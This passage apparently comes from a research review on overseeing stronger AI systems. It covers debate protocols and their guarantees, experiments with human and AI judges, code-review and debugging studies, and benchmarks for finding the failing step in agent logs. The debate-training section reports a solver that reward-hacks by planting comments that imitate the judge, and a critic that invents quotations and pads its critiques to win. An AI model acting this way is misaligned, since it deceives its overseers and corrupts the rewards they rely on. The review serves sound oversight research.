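Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. In ordinary debate, the honest opponent would have to guess the false one, with a one in ten chance of being right. The chance of picking correctly in all three rounds of a three-round debate would be one in 1,000. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator instead gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them.

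The prover then has to pick a subclaim for the judge. If it says that 90% is too low, it has a nine in ten chance of gaining 0.1 because the subclaim is true, and a one in ten chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. Its average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if the prover said that 90% is too high. The prover could gain only by knowing where the flaw is, so if neither AI can find it, the prover loses the debate.

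An honest prover does better. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and a dishonest estimator gives them the same probabilities as before. The prover says that 90% is too low and gains 0.1 every time. It lost its opening reward when the estimator put the main claim at 0%, so the rewards grow each round to ensure that the later gain exceeds this loss.

This gain shrinks as the number of subclaims rises. With 1,000 subclaims, a dishonest estimator could give each one a probability of 99.9%, and the honest prover would gain only 0.001. A judge who wrongly rejected one true subclaim in 1,000 would cancel that gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* · *ε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a limit set in advance.

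For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be correct, a single error invalidates the conclusion, so *ρ* is 1,000. Evidence from many independent sources is therefore much more stable than a long proof. The researchers suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a program can check them, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

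Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can answer all the subclaims and has a stable argument. Its average reward is then at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* measures how many levels of subclaims the debate can go through. Soundness means that for any prover there is an honest estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

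(share of questions answered correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, while one that is right half the time earns at most about half of that. Training can therefore reward correct answers even though the difference in any single debate is small.

Soundness does not depend on stability. If the only arguments the prover can find are unstable, it loses even when its answer is right, because the protocol can't distinguish its argument from an obfuscated one. Rejecting both kinds of argument is safer than accepting both, but it means the prover can't convince the judge of many true answers.

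The 2026 correction changed the definition of stability after three of the researchers found that the original definition had led to an error in the main theorem. The original definition used conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The new one uses the probability that each subclaim is wrong, without conditioning on the others. It covers the case in the example, where each estimate is nearly right but together they make the conclusion false. The corrected theorem again provides both guarantees.

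The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on the computation the estimator needs includes the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

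In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers, and carefully matched the rewards to the theory. They still ran into misaligned incentives, as the paper's full title indicates.

### What experiments with judges have measured

Most debate experiments have measured whether the judge picks the right answer, not whether the judge can locate the error. In the first, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two AIs chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

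The next experiments used written debates about stories that only the debaters could read. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarize the main results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found benefits with AI debaters too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, with more mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to debate made judges more accurate. All the reported gains concern the judge's final choice.

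When the text is hidden from the judge, debate can help without anyone finding a flaw in an argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debaters in such experiments show the judge evidence from the passage. A judge who sees the decisive quotation may not need to follow the rest of the debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden texts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges were either non-expert humans or AI models weaker than the debaters. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. All judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate.

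| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for humans and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. A single AI consultant arguing for one statement did not help human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. However, 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements, and most of the AI judges had less room to improve because they already knew many of the answers. Combining several people's judgments worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

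Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates among themselves, which gave some evidence on whether true claims are easier to defend. They instructed each judge to hold a correct or a false belief about the topic. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed, and they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Any advantage for the truth therefore seems to depend partly on which models are judging.

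The experiment recorded the judges' answers and confidence, but not which of the debaters' claims they thought was false or why. A judge might have changed sides because one AI exposed a mistake or because it sounded more knowledgeable.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a problem in programming, logic or mathematics. An equally strong critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge from the same family of models decided whether the solution was correct. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, compared with hearing only from the AI that had solved the problem. The gain came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In programming, for example, the critic could point to a difficult test case that the solution failed.

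But the judges often seemed to adopt the critic's opinion without checking it. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. The weakest judges mostly summarized the arguments, and when they tried to check them, they got simple arithmetic wrong. Elasky and colleagues scored only the verdict, so a judge who copied a correct critic scored as well as one who understood the error.

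Further rounds of argument made little difference. On programming problems, the stronger Qwen pair scored 0.833 with rebuttals and 0.846 without them, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. If a dispute had to narrow before the judge could settle it, rebuttals should have helped. The critics' first objections may already have been specific enough, or the judges may have made up their minds before the rebuttals. The critics were also free to agree with the solution, so many of the exchanges involved no real disagreement.

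Researchers could separate these explanations by running debates on work whose first error is known, as in the FindTheFlaws datasets. They could record whether the debate ends at that error and whether the judge can explain what is wrong there.

### Training against an opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied debate as a training method, the use that the original proposal intended. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the other, the judge also read a critique by the model being trained, which in this second role was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

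Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. It inserted comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The critic's gain at the peak is small, but the solver also kept its accuracy as training went on, which matters when developers have no true answers they can use to decide when to stop.

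Giving the solver a second turn to answer the critique didn't help with the normal judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Extra rounds may therefore matter most when the judge can't solve the problem alone.

This experiment also measured only the judge's verdict on whether the final answer was correct, and finding a flaw in the reasoning was not enough to decide that. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who finds such a flaw may have to solve the problem again, which they consider much harder than recognizing a single error. They say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

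The researchers read some of the debates to see what the critic had learned. It often identified steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. It also objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem, and when the judge was weakened, it invented quotations from the solution. In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver after training.

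Another test suggests that finding errors was not the critic's main difficulty. The model learned to classify a fixed set of solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the model to learn from. Even an opponent that knows a solution is wrong may therefore fail to convince a weak judge.

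The researchers also had to restrict the critic because it could mislead the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. This kept the judge reliable, but a critic that finds a subtle error may not have enough room to explain it.

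## Finding and fixing bugs: code review and debugging

In software, a failing test can settle whether the work contains an error, a question that critics and debaters have to argue about. Suppose a test of the shop's billing program enters the order for 12 boxes of pens, and the program returns a total of 142.56 instead of the expected 129.60. The programmer now knows that there is a bug and can reproduce it at will. Debugging is the remaining work of finding the cause and fixing it.

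Code review usually happens earlier than debugging. A programmer proposes a change, the existing tests pass, and a colleague reads the change before it becomes part of the program. The colleague has to detect and locate any error in the same reading, and the change may not contain one. Experiments on debugging therefore show how people locate and repair errors they have already detected, while experiments on code review measure detection and localization together.

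### Where programmers spend their time

Hirsch and Hofer (2021) asked 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed. Locating a bug was harder than reproducing or fixing it. But the survey relies on memory and covers only fixed bugs, so it leaves out any that the programmers located but never worked out how to fix.

In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues gave 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, 27 real bugs from find and grep, two widely used programs for searching files. For each bug, the participants got a short report, the code and a failing test. They had to name the parts of the code that explained the bug, describe how it came about and write a patch, a change to the code that fixes it.

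The participants estimated that they spent an average of 32 minutes explaining a bug and 16 minutes patching it. The 32 minutes include diagnosis as well as localization, and some participants had trouble separating explaining from fixing. Still, the hardest cases fit the bottleneck claim well. Three of the four bugs that participants rated very difficult to diagnose needed only a one-line fix. In one of them, grep crashed far from the line that had corrupted its memory.

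For most bugs, more than 75% of the participants independently named the same location, and on average 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis. Agreement among the physics annotators was much lower, at 43%, but their task was stricter, because they had to name a single first error while these participants could name up to five places. Describing a bug as a single "faulty line" simplifies what a programmer has to find, since a typical explanation referred to ten statements in three or four separate parts of the code, often in different functions or files.

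The patches were less reliable than the diagnoses. Of 290 patches, 282 made the failing test pass, but the researchers judged only 182 correct. More than a third of the patches that passed the test were wrong. The researchers sorted the 108 incorrect patches by type of error.

| Problem with the patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| It broke something that had worked before | 60 |
| It fixed the bug in only some cases | 22 |
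| It removed the symptom and left the cause | 19 |
| It worked around the bug by changing something it should have left alone | 7 |

One of the bugs shows how a patch can fix only some cases. A user who asked find for files less than two days old got files exactly two days old, because the program skipped past the minus sign in "-2" before reading the number a second time. One participant's patch restored the minus sign but not the plus sign, so searches for files *more* than two days old stayed broken, which a test that searches only for newer files can't reveal.

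These participants were relatively strong overseers. Böhme and colleagues had invited 89 professionals, and most of them dropped out, some after seeing how hard the task was. In a pilot, five graduate students who rated themselves as advanced or expert programmers in the same language fixed about one bug each in a day. The professionals averaged 27 bugs in 21.5 hours, about ten times as fast. The pilot was too small to show whether the students got stuck on finding the bugs or on fixing them, but it shows that a failing test is of limited use to someone who lacks the skill to find and fix the bug behind it.

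### Whether a list of suspect lines helps

Software researchers have spent decades on tools that locate bugs automatically. One common kind compares the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. Tarantula, an early example, gives each line a suspicion score of

*F* / (*F* + *P*)

where *F* is the share of failing tests that run the line and *P* is the share of passing tests that run it.

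Suppose the shop's program takes 1% off every discounted order, whatever the discount should be. Ten tests check the program. Two orders with a 10% discount fail, one order with a 1% discount passes, and seven orders without a discount pass. The line that calculates the discount runs in both failing tests and in one of the eight passing tests, so its score is 1 / (1 + 0.125) = 0.89. The line that prints the total runs in every test and scores 0.5. The tool correctly points to the discount calculation, but every other line that runs only when there is a discount also scores 0.89, so the scores don't show which of these lines has the bug.

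*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested whether Tarantula's ranked lists helped graduate students debug. Across two experiments, 34 students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs, one in a Tetris game and a harder one in a program that reads XML files. In the main experiment, students with the list were not significantly faster on either bug. Only the ten strongest students clearly benefited, and only on Tetris, where those with the list took about 9 minutes and those without it took more than 14.

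Changing the faulty line's position on the list had no significant effect. For some students, the researchers moved it from 7th to 35th place in Tetris and from 83rd to 16th in the XML program. With ten students in this part of the study, however, only a very large effect would have shown up. The students jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own guess about the cause, rather than reading from top to bottom. Four of those with the demoted Tetris line didn't need it, because they opened the line in third place, which belonged to the same function and was just as useful to them.

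Parnin and Orso found in their logs that ten students had opened the faulty line, but only one of them stopped using the tool at that point. The others kept inspecting lines for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso conclude that seeing the faulty statement is generally not enough to understand a bug.

This experiment shows that people can be bad at judging whether a suspect line is faulty. The students looked at the faulty line and failed to recognize it, but nobody had told them it was the faulty one, and it was one suspect among dozens. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing an error's location is worth little, since it didn't test what people do with a confirmed location. An overseer who gets a list of possible errors from an AI is in the students' position, because those errors are unconfirmed too.

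A later experiment with better lists had a very different result. For *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (2016), Xia, Bao and colleagues recruited 36 professionals and used 16 real bugs from four Java projects, the smallest with 22,000 lines of code. They made up lists of ten lines that always included the faulty code, rather than testing an existing tool.

| List of suspects | Place of the faulty code | Average time to find the cause and fix it |
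|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1st to 5th | 11 minutes |
| Mediocre | 6th to 10th | 16 minutes |
| None | | 26 minutes |

Both lists reduced debugging time by a statistically significant amount. The accurate list cut it by more than half, so localization was most of the work when the list was short and dependable. Participants spent the remaining 11 minutes picking out the right line, understanding it and fixing it.

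However, several features of the design favored the lists. The participants received tests but no description of the bug, which made any hint about its location more valuable. Xia and colleagues also left out bugs that seemed too difficult to fix, for instance because they would need many new lines. The other entries on each list were random lines that the tests had run, which may be easier to dismiss than the mistakes of a real tool. Xia and colleagues also describe a contrary experiment, in which Xie and colleagues used 17 debugging tasks on programs of at most 500 lines and concluded that such tools could weaken programmers' ability to find faults. The participants in that experiment were students, and programs that short may not require a localization tool.

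The experiments suggest that a list helps when it is short enough to check and nearly always right. A tool that also explains how a line is connected to the failure may help more. Parnin and Orso describe Whyline, which lets a user click on part of a program's display and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue, then shows the statements responsible. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, Whyline users finished twice as fast as people with an ordinary debugger. Many of Parnin and Orso's participants wanted similar explanations and asked why a line was on the list.

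### Failing to look and failing to recognize

Without a failing test, even people who are looking for flaws miss many of them. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws, none of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

A reviewer can miss a flaw because they never consider that kind of problem, or because they consider it but don't see it in the code. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues partly separated these two causes in an experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). Without mentioning security, they asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Each version of the change had one of two flaws,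 both created by accepting user input without checking it.

The first flaw was SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting the user insert their own command. The second let employees buy a negative number of vacation days, and the company would then pay them. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and those who had missed it could look again.

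| Result | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 of 80 (16%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The familiar flaw was about three times as likely to be found in the first review. The paper describes it as seven times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio.

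The warning told reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, so the second review tested only whether they could locate it. Of the 28 reviewers who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Several of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security, so they had missed it at first because they weren't looking for vulnerabilities. Of the 52 who had missed the negative number, only 7 found it, although they had just 140 or so lines of code to search. Most of them probably looked but didn't recognize the problem. A reviewer doesn't need special expertise in security to see that a program should refuse an order for minus three days, but there is no well-known example of this bug to remind them to check for it.

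The division is rough, because people could find the vulnerability on a second reading even without a warning. Some of those who failed twice said they had not paid enough attention. Others mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability and so believed they had already found it. An overseer who is told only that an error exists may likewise stop at the wrong one.

Developers often seem not to look for security problems in everyday code review either. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, most did not immediately mention security as a focus.

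*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly by randomly assigning 150 reviewers to four conditions. All of them reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users, which contained two flaws. The program wrote private user data to a log file when something went wrong, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long known how to break.

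| Instructions | Found the private data in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review it for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 items | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 7 items tailored to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling reviewers what general kind of problem to look for made a very large difference, although they did not know whether the code contained a vulnerability. The more exact descriptions in the checklists added no significant benefit, even though both lists included items that pointed to the two flaws and the short one listed only points relevant to this code.

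Even with the instruction, more than half of the reviewers who were looking for security problems missed the private data in the log, mostly because they overlooked it or didn't know enough to see that it mattered. Reviewers who missed the problem with MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. The results count only the flaws that reviewers found, so they don't show whether the instruction led to more false alarms or drew attention away from other bugs.

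It is therefore easy to get reviewers to look for a flaw if whoever assigns the review knows what to ask for. The researchers in these experiments knew because they had planted the flaws. An overseer of a more capable AI may not know which kinds of error to expect, and asking reviewers to look for security problems would do little to reveal a statistical error, for example.

### When AI writes the code and reviews it

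Reviewers can also fail to look because they have too much to read. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The company made up the difference largely with automated review.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
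| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because there were so many more changes, people still commented on more of them in total than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, if the percentages and the growth in volume refer to the same period. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and then approve it without comment, so these figures don't show exactly how much attention they gave.

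Reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same developer and found that those labeled as written by AI were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. Human review thinned as the volume of code grew.

The flat rate of reversals is some evidence that this did little immediate damage, but weak evidence about missed bugs, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old bugs or new ones in AI-written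 code.

The 84% measures how many changes the AI reviewers covered, so it also doesn't show how many errors they caught. He and colleagues note that evaluation of such reviewers is only beginning. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, and that an AI reviews 84% of all changes, notices half of the bugs in those and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. It would review 42 of the flawed changes and catch 21 bugs, but it would also raise about 80 false alarms. Developers would have to check about 100 objections to find the 21 bugs, and the AI would miss the other 29. The experiments with CriticGPT suggest that developers can't fix this simply by asking for more comments, because critiques with more comments also contained more invented problems.

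AI reviewers have one advantage over the people in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. A company can instruct them to look for security problems in every change, and they don't get bored. This should help when reviewers miss a problem because they aren't looking for it, but much less when they look and don't recognize it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts. The paper cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' ability to read and debug code. If that effect lasts, people who rely on AI to write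 their code will gradually get worse at overseeing it.

### What a failing test leaves to a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that can search, edit and run a program. Given a bug report, it typically divides the work much as a programmer would.

1. It searches for files that seem related to the report.
2. It reads the most likely ones and narrows the problem down to particular functions and lines.
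3. It edits those lines.
4. It runs tests. If they fail, it revises the patch or goes back to look elsewhere.

Some systems follow these steps in a fixed order, while others let the agent move between them in any order. The last step helps with localization as well as detection, because a patch that leaves the failure unchanged suggests the agent may have been working in the wrong place.

The earlier measurements with true locations show how much of the difficulty lies in the first two steps. *Beyond Localization* found that giving each repair system the true locations reduced its failures by only 9% to 19%, so most failures remained. The agents that Shi, Yang and Chen tested needed even less help with the search, since they nearly always found a correct file on their own, though not necessarily the right lines.

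Knowing a bug's location seems to help people more than it helps AI agents, since the professionals in the experiment by Xia and colleagues finished in less than half the time when they had it. The two results measure different things, because a person who takes 26 minutes to fix a bug has still fixed it. But the difference could plausibly be real. An agent can search and read thousands of lines in the time a person needs to read a page, so the part of debugging that takes people longest is comparatively quick for an AI.

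Knowing where a bug is can also improve the repair in ways that tests don't measure. In the Linux kernel experiment described earlier, an agent that knew which files to change was less likely to merely suppress the crash. Parnin and Orso saw something similar with the Tetris bug, which was a wrong setting for the number of positions a square block can take. Quite a few students without the list stopped the failure by changing the code that rotates the blocks, and left the setting as it was. None of the students with the list did this. The groups were small, but both cases suggest that someone who doesn't know where an error comes from is more likely to hide it.

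The tests in such experiments may also make repair look easier than it is. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that automated repair produced fewer correct patches and took longer with tests provided by a program's users than with tests written by its developers. This is probably because a developer who understands a bug can write a test that runs little besides the faulty code, which narrows down where the bug is. Today's coding agents may depend less on the test than these older repair tools did, because they can also read the bug report. But a weak overseer's tests will probably resemble the users' tests more than the developers'.

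Once a test has failed, people and coding agents struggle with different steps. People spend most of the remaining time finding and understanding the bug, although they go wrong most often in the repair. For coding agents, measurements suggest that repair is the larger obstacle, though localization still causes a minority of failures. For both, part of the apparent repair problem is a problem of detecting faults that the test doesn't cover. Most of the incorrect patches in the study by Böhme and colleagues passed the test they were written to pass, and the most common fault was that they broke something else. An overseer who receives such a patch is in the position of a code reviewer, with no failing test to show that anything is wrong.

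## Finding the cause of failure in long AI agent runs

An overseer may know that an AI agent failed without knowing why. For example, a customer complains about a refund, and the log of the agent's work contains a hundred actions. Failure attribution means finding which agent and which action caused the failure. Like debugging, it starts from a known failure, but the cause is usually a single decision in a long run, and the agent might decide differently if run again.

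A failure often appears far from its cause. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents planning a trip for a family of five on a budget of $3,000. One agent collects places to stay and transport options. Another combines lodging for $2,880 with transport for $720, which is $600 over budget. The second agent can't fix this by choosing again from the same list, because no place on it is both suitable for the family and cheap enough. The first agent has to search again, even though the overspending only appeared in the second agent's work.

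Mistakes also spread from agent to agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a wrong tool call gets passed along until the original mistake is hard to see. Agents correct many of their own mistakes, so the first one in a log may be harmless. In runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents led by a coordinator, Chen and colleagues found that an AI checker identified the decisive step in 52% of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third.

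### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for finding the cause of failure in AI agent runs. It contains 184 failures by 127 systems that tried to answer questions using web searches and other tools. A program assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, has logs of 5 to 130 steps.

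Three experts looked for the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. This is one of several competing definitions of the failure step. They often had to revisit websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per failure.

The researchers then tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the responsible agent and step. It read the whole log at once, read step by step until it noticed a mistake, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results from when GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original question and when it wasn't.

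| Method | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

The study's best-known results are 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step, both averaged over the two kinds of log. The first result comes from reading the whole log, which was the best method for finding the agent, and the second from reading step by step, which was best for finding the step. On short logs, even the best method for finding the step barely beat a random guess.

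Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires an overview of the run, while a long text makes it harder to pick out a single step. Binary search works well when two parties disagree, because a referee can compare their reports at the halfway point. GPT-4o had only one log, so it had to guess which half contained the mistake.

GPT-4o did better with two methods combined, finding the right step in 12.3% of the long logs when it first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps. This took about 149,000 tokens (small units of text) per log, compared with 17,000 for reading the whole log once. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three basic methods scored close to zero. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that in the long logs, a small Qwen model often chose a step more than 30 steps away from the right one.

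Unreliable guesses about individual runs can still be useful in aggregate. Across the long logs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but an overseer who wants to restart a particular run still needs to know which step caused the failure.

### What raised the scores

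Later studies found the step that caused the failure much more often. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved the prompt. Chen and colleagues supplied fuller logs and then let the checker re-run parts of the task. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically for failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models.

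| Change | Logs | Right step before | Right step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance to the prompt | Who&When, long | 6% | 24% |
| Using Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-4o (separate studies) | Who&When, long | 8% | 39% |
| Adding what each agent saw and how the system was set up | Chen and colleagues | 17% | 30% |
| Re-running suspected steps as well | Chen and colleagues | 30% | 33% |
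| Using a trained model instead of prompting DeepSeek-V4-Pro | TracerTraj | 33% | 63% |

These gains are not directly comparable because the studies used different logs and models, but each change addresses a different reason for the poor early results.

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and messages it received. If an agent uses a wrong price, a checker can't tell whether that agent misread the price or another agent supplied the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that these gaps make at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. Developers can fix this by keeping better records, but an overseer of someone else's system may not have access to those records.

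The trained model nearly doubled the score, but it is uncertain how well this carries over to other systems. The TracerTraj labels come from an automated process that also plants errors, so the model may have learned to recognize planted errors. Models can also learn where errors usually occur. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Training does make attribution faster. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its small model beats prompted language models at finding the step that caused the failure in Who&When, and takes 0.61 seconds per short log, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest of those methods.

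Some of the early answers counted as failures were probably reasonable. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the official label uncertain in 14. They saw no clear error at the labeled step in 7 of these, and in 9 the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with potentially its own decisive mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the official label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

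In and colleagues go further and argue that benchmarks that accept only one answer are the main reason models appear bad at failure attribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because newer models do much better on the same single-answer labels. On the long logs, five leading models named the right step in 25% to 39% of cases, while seven small open models did so in 0% to 11%.

### Why direct prompting fails

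In their mechanistic study, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the small models lacked the information needed to find the failing step or had it but didn't use it in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations at each step of the log to predict which step caused the failure. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. On the long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

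The researchers then tried to get this information into the model's answers. They found internal components that often focused on the failing step, and used the step these components focused on to influence the components that produce the answer. With this method, called grafting, Qwen identified the right step in 30.2% of the short logs and 10.7% of the long ones.

The researchers conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. However, they trained the probe on labeled failures, but not the prompted models. The probe may have learned what failing steps in this benchmark look like, even if the model made no judgment about them. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, although the researchers also used labeled examples to choose the components.

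The long-log results are also fragile because the test probably had only 28 logs, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/28. Grafting helped Qwen with just one more of them. The study did not probe any large models, so it can't show whether they have the same gap. The best prompted large models did better than every probe of a small model.

### Good labels and missed first errors

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to label every step of a run as helpful, neutral or harmful. Human experts had already labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs this way. A neutral step might be a visit to a valid web address that returns an error. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also count as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

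The strongest of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly. But it found the first harmful step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs.

For example, suppose the shop's agent takes a price from last year's list in step 3 of a ten-step run, and every later step depends on that price. Steps 3 to 10 all count as harmful. A checker that notices the problem only at step 5 and labels steps 5 to 10 as harmful gets eight of the ten labels right but misses the first error. Fan and colleagues suspect that late detection like this is the main reason for the gap, because it is easier to see that later steps are wrong than to find the first error.

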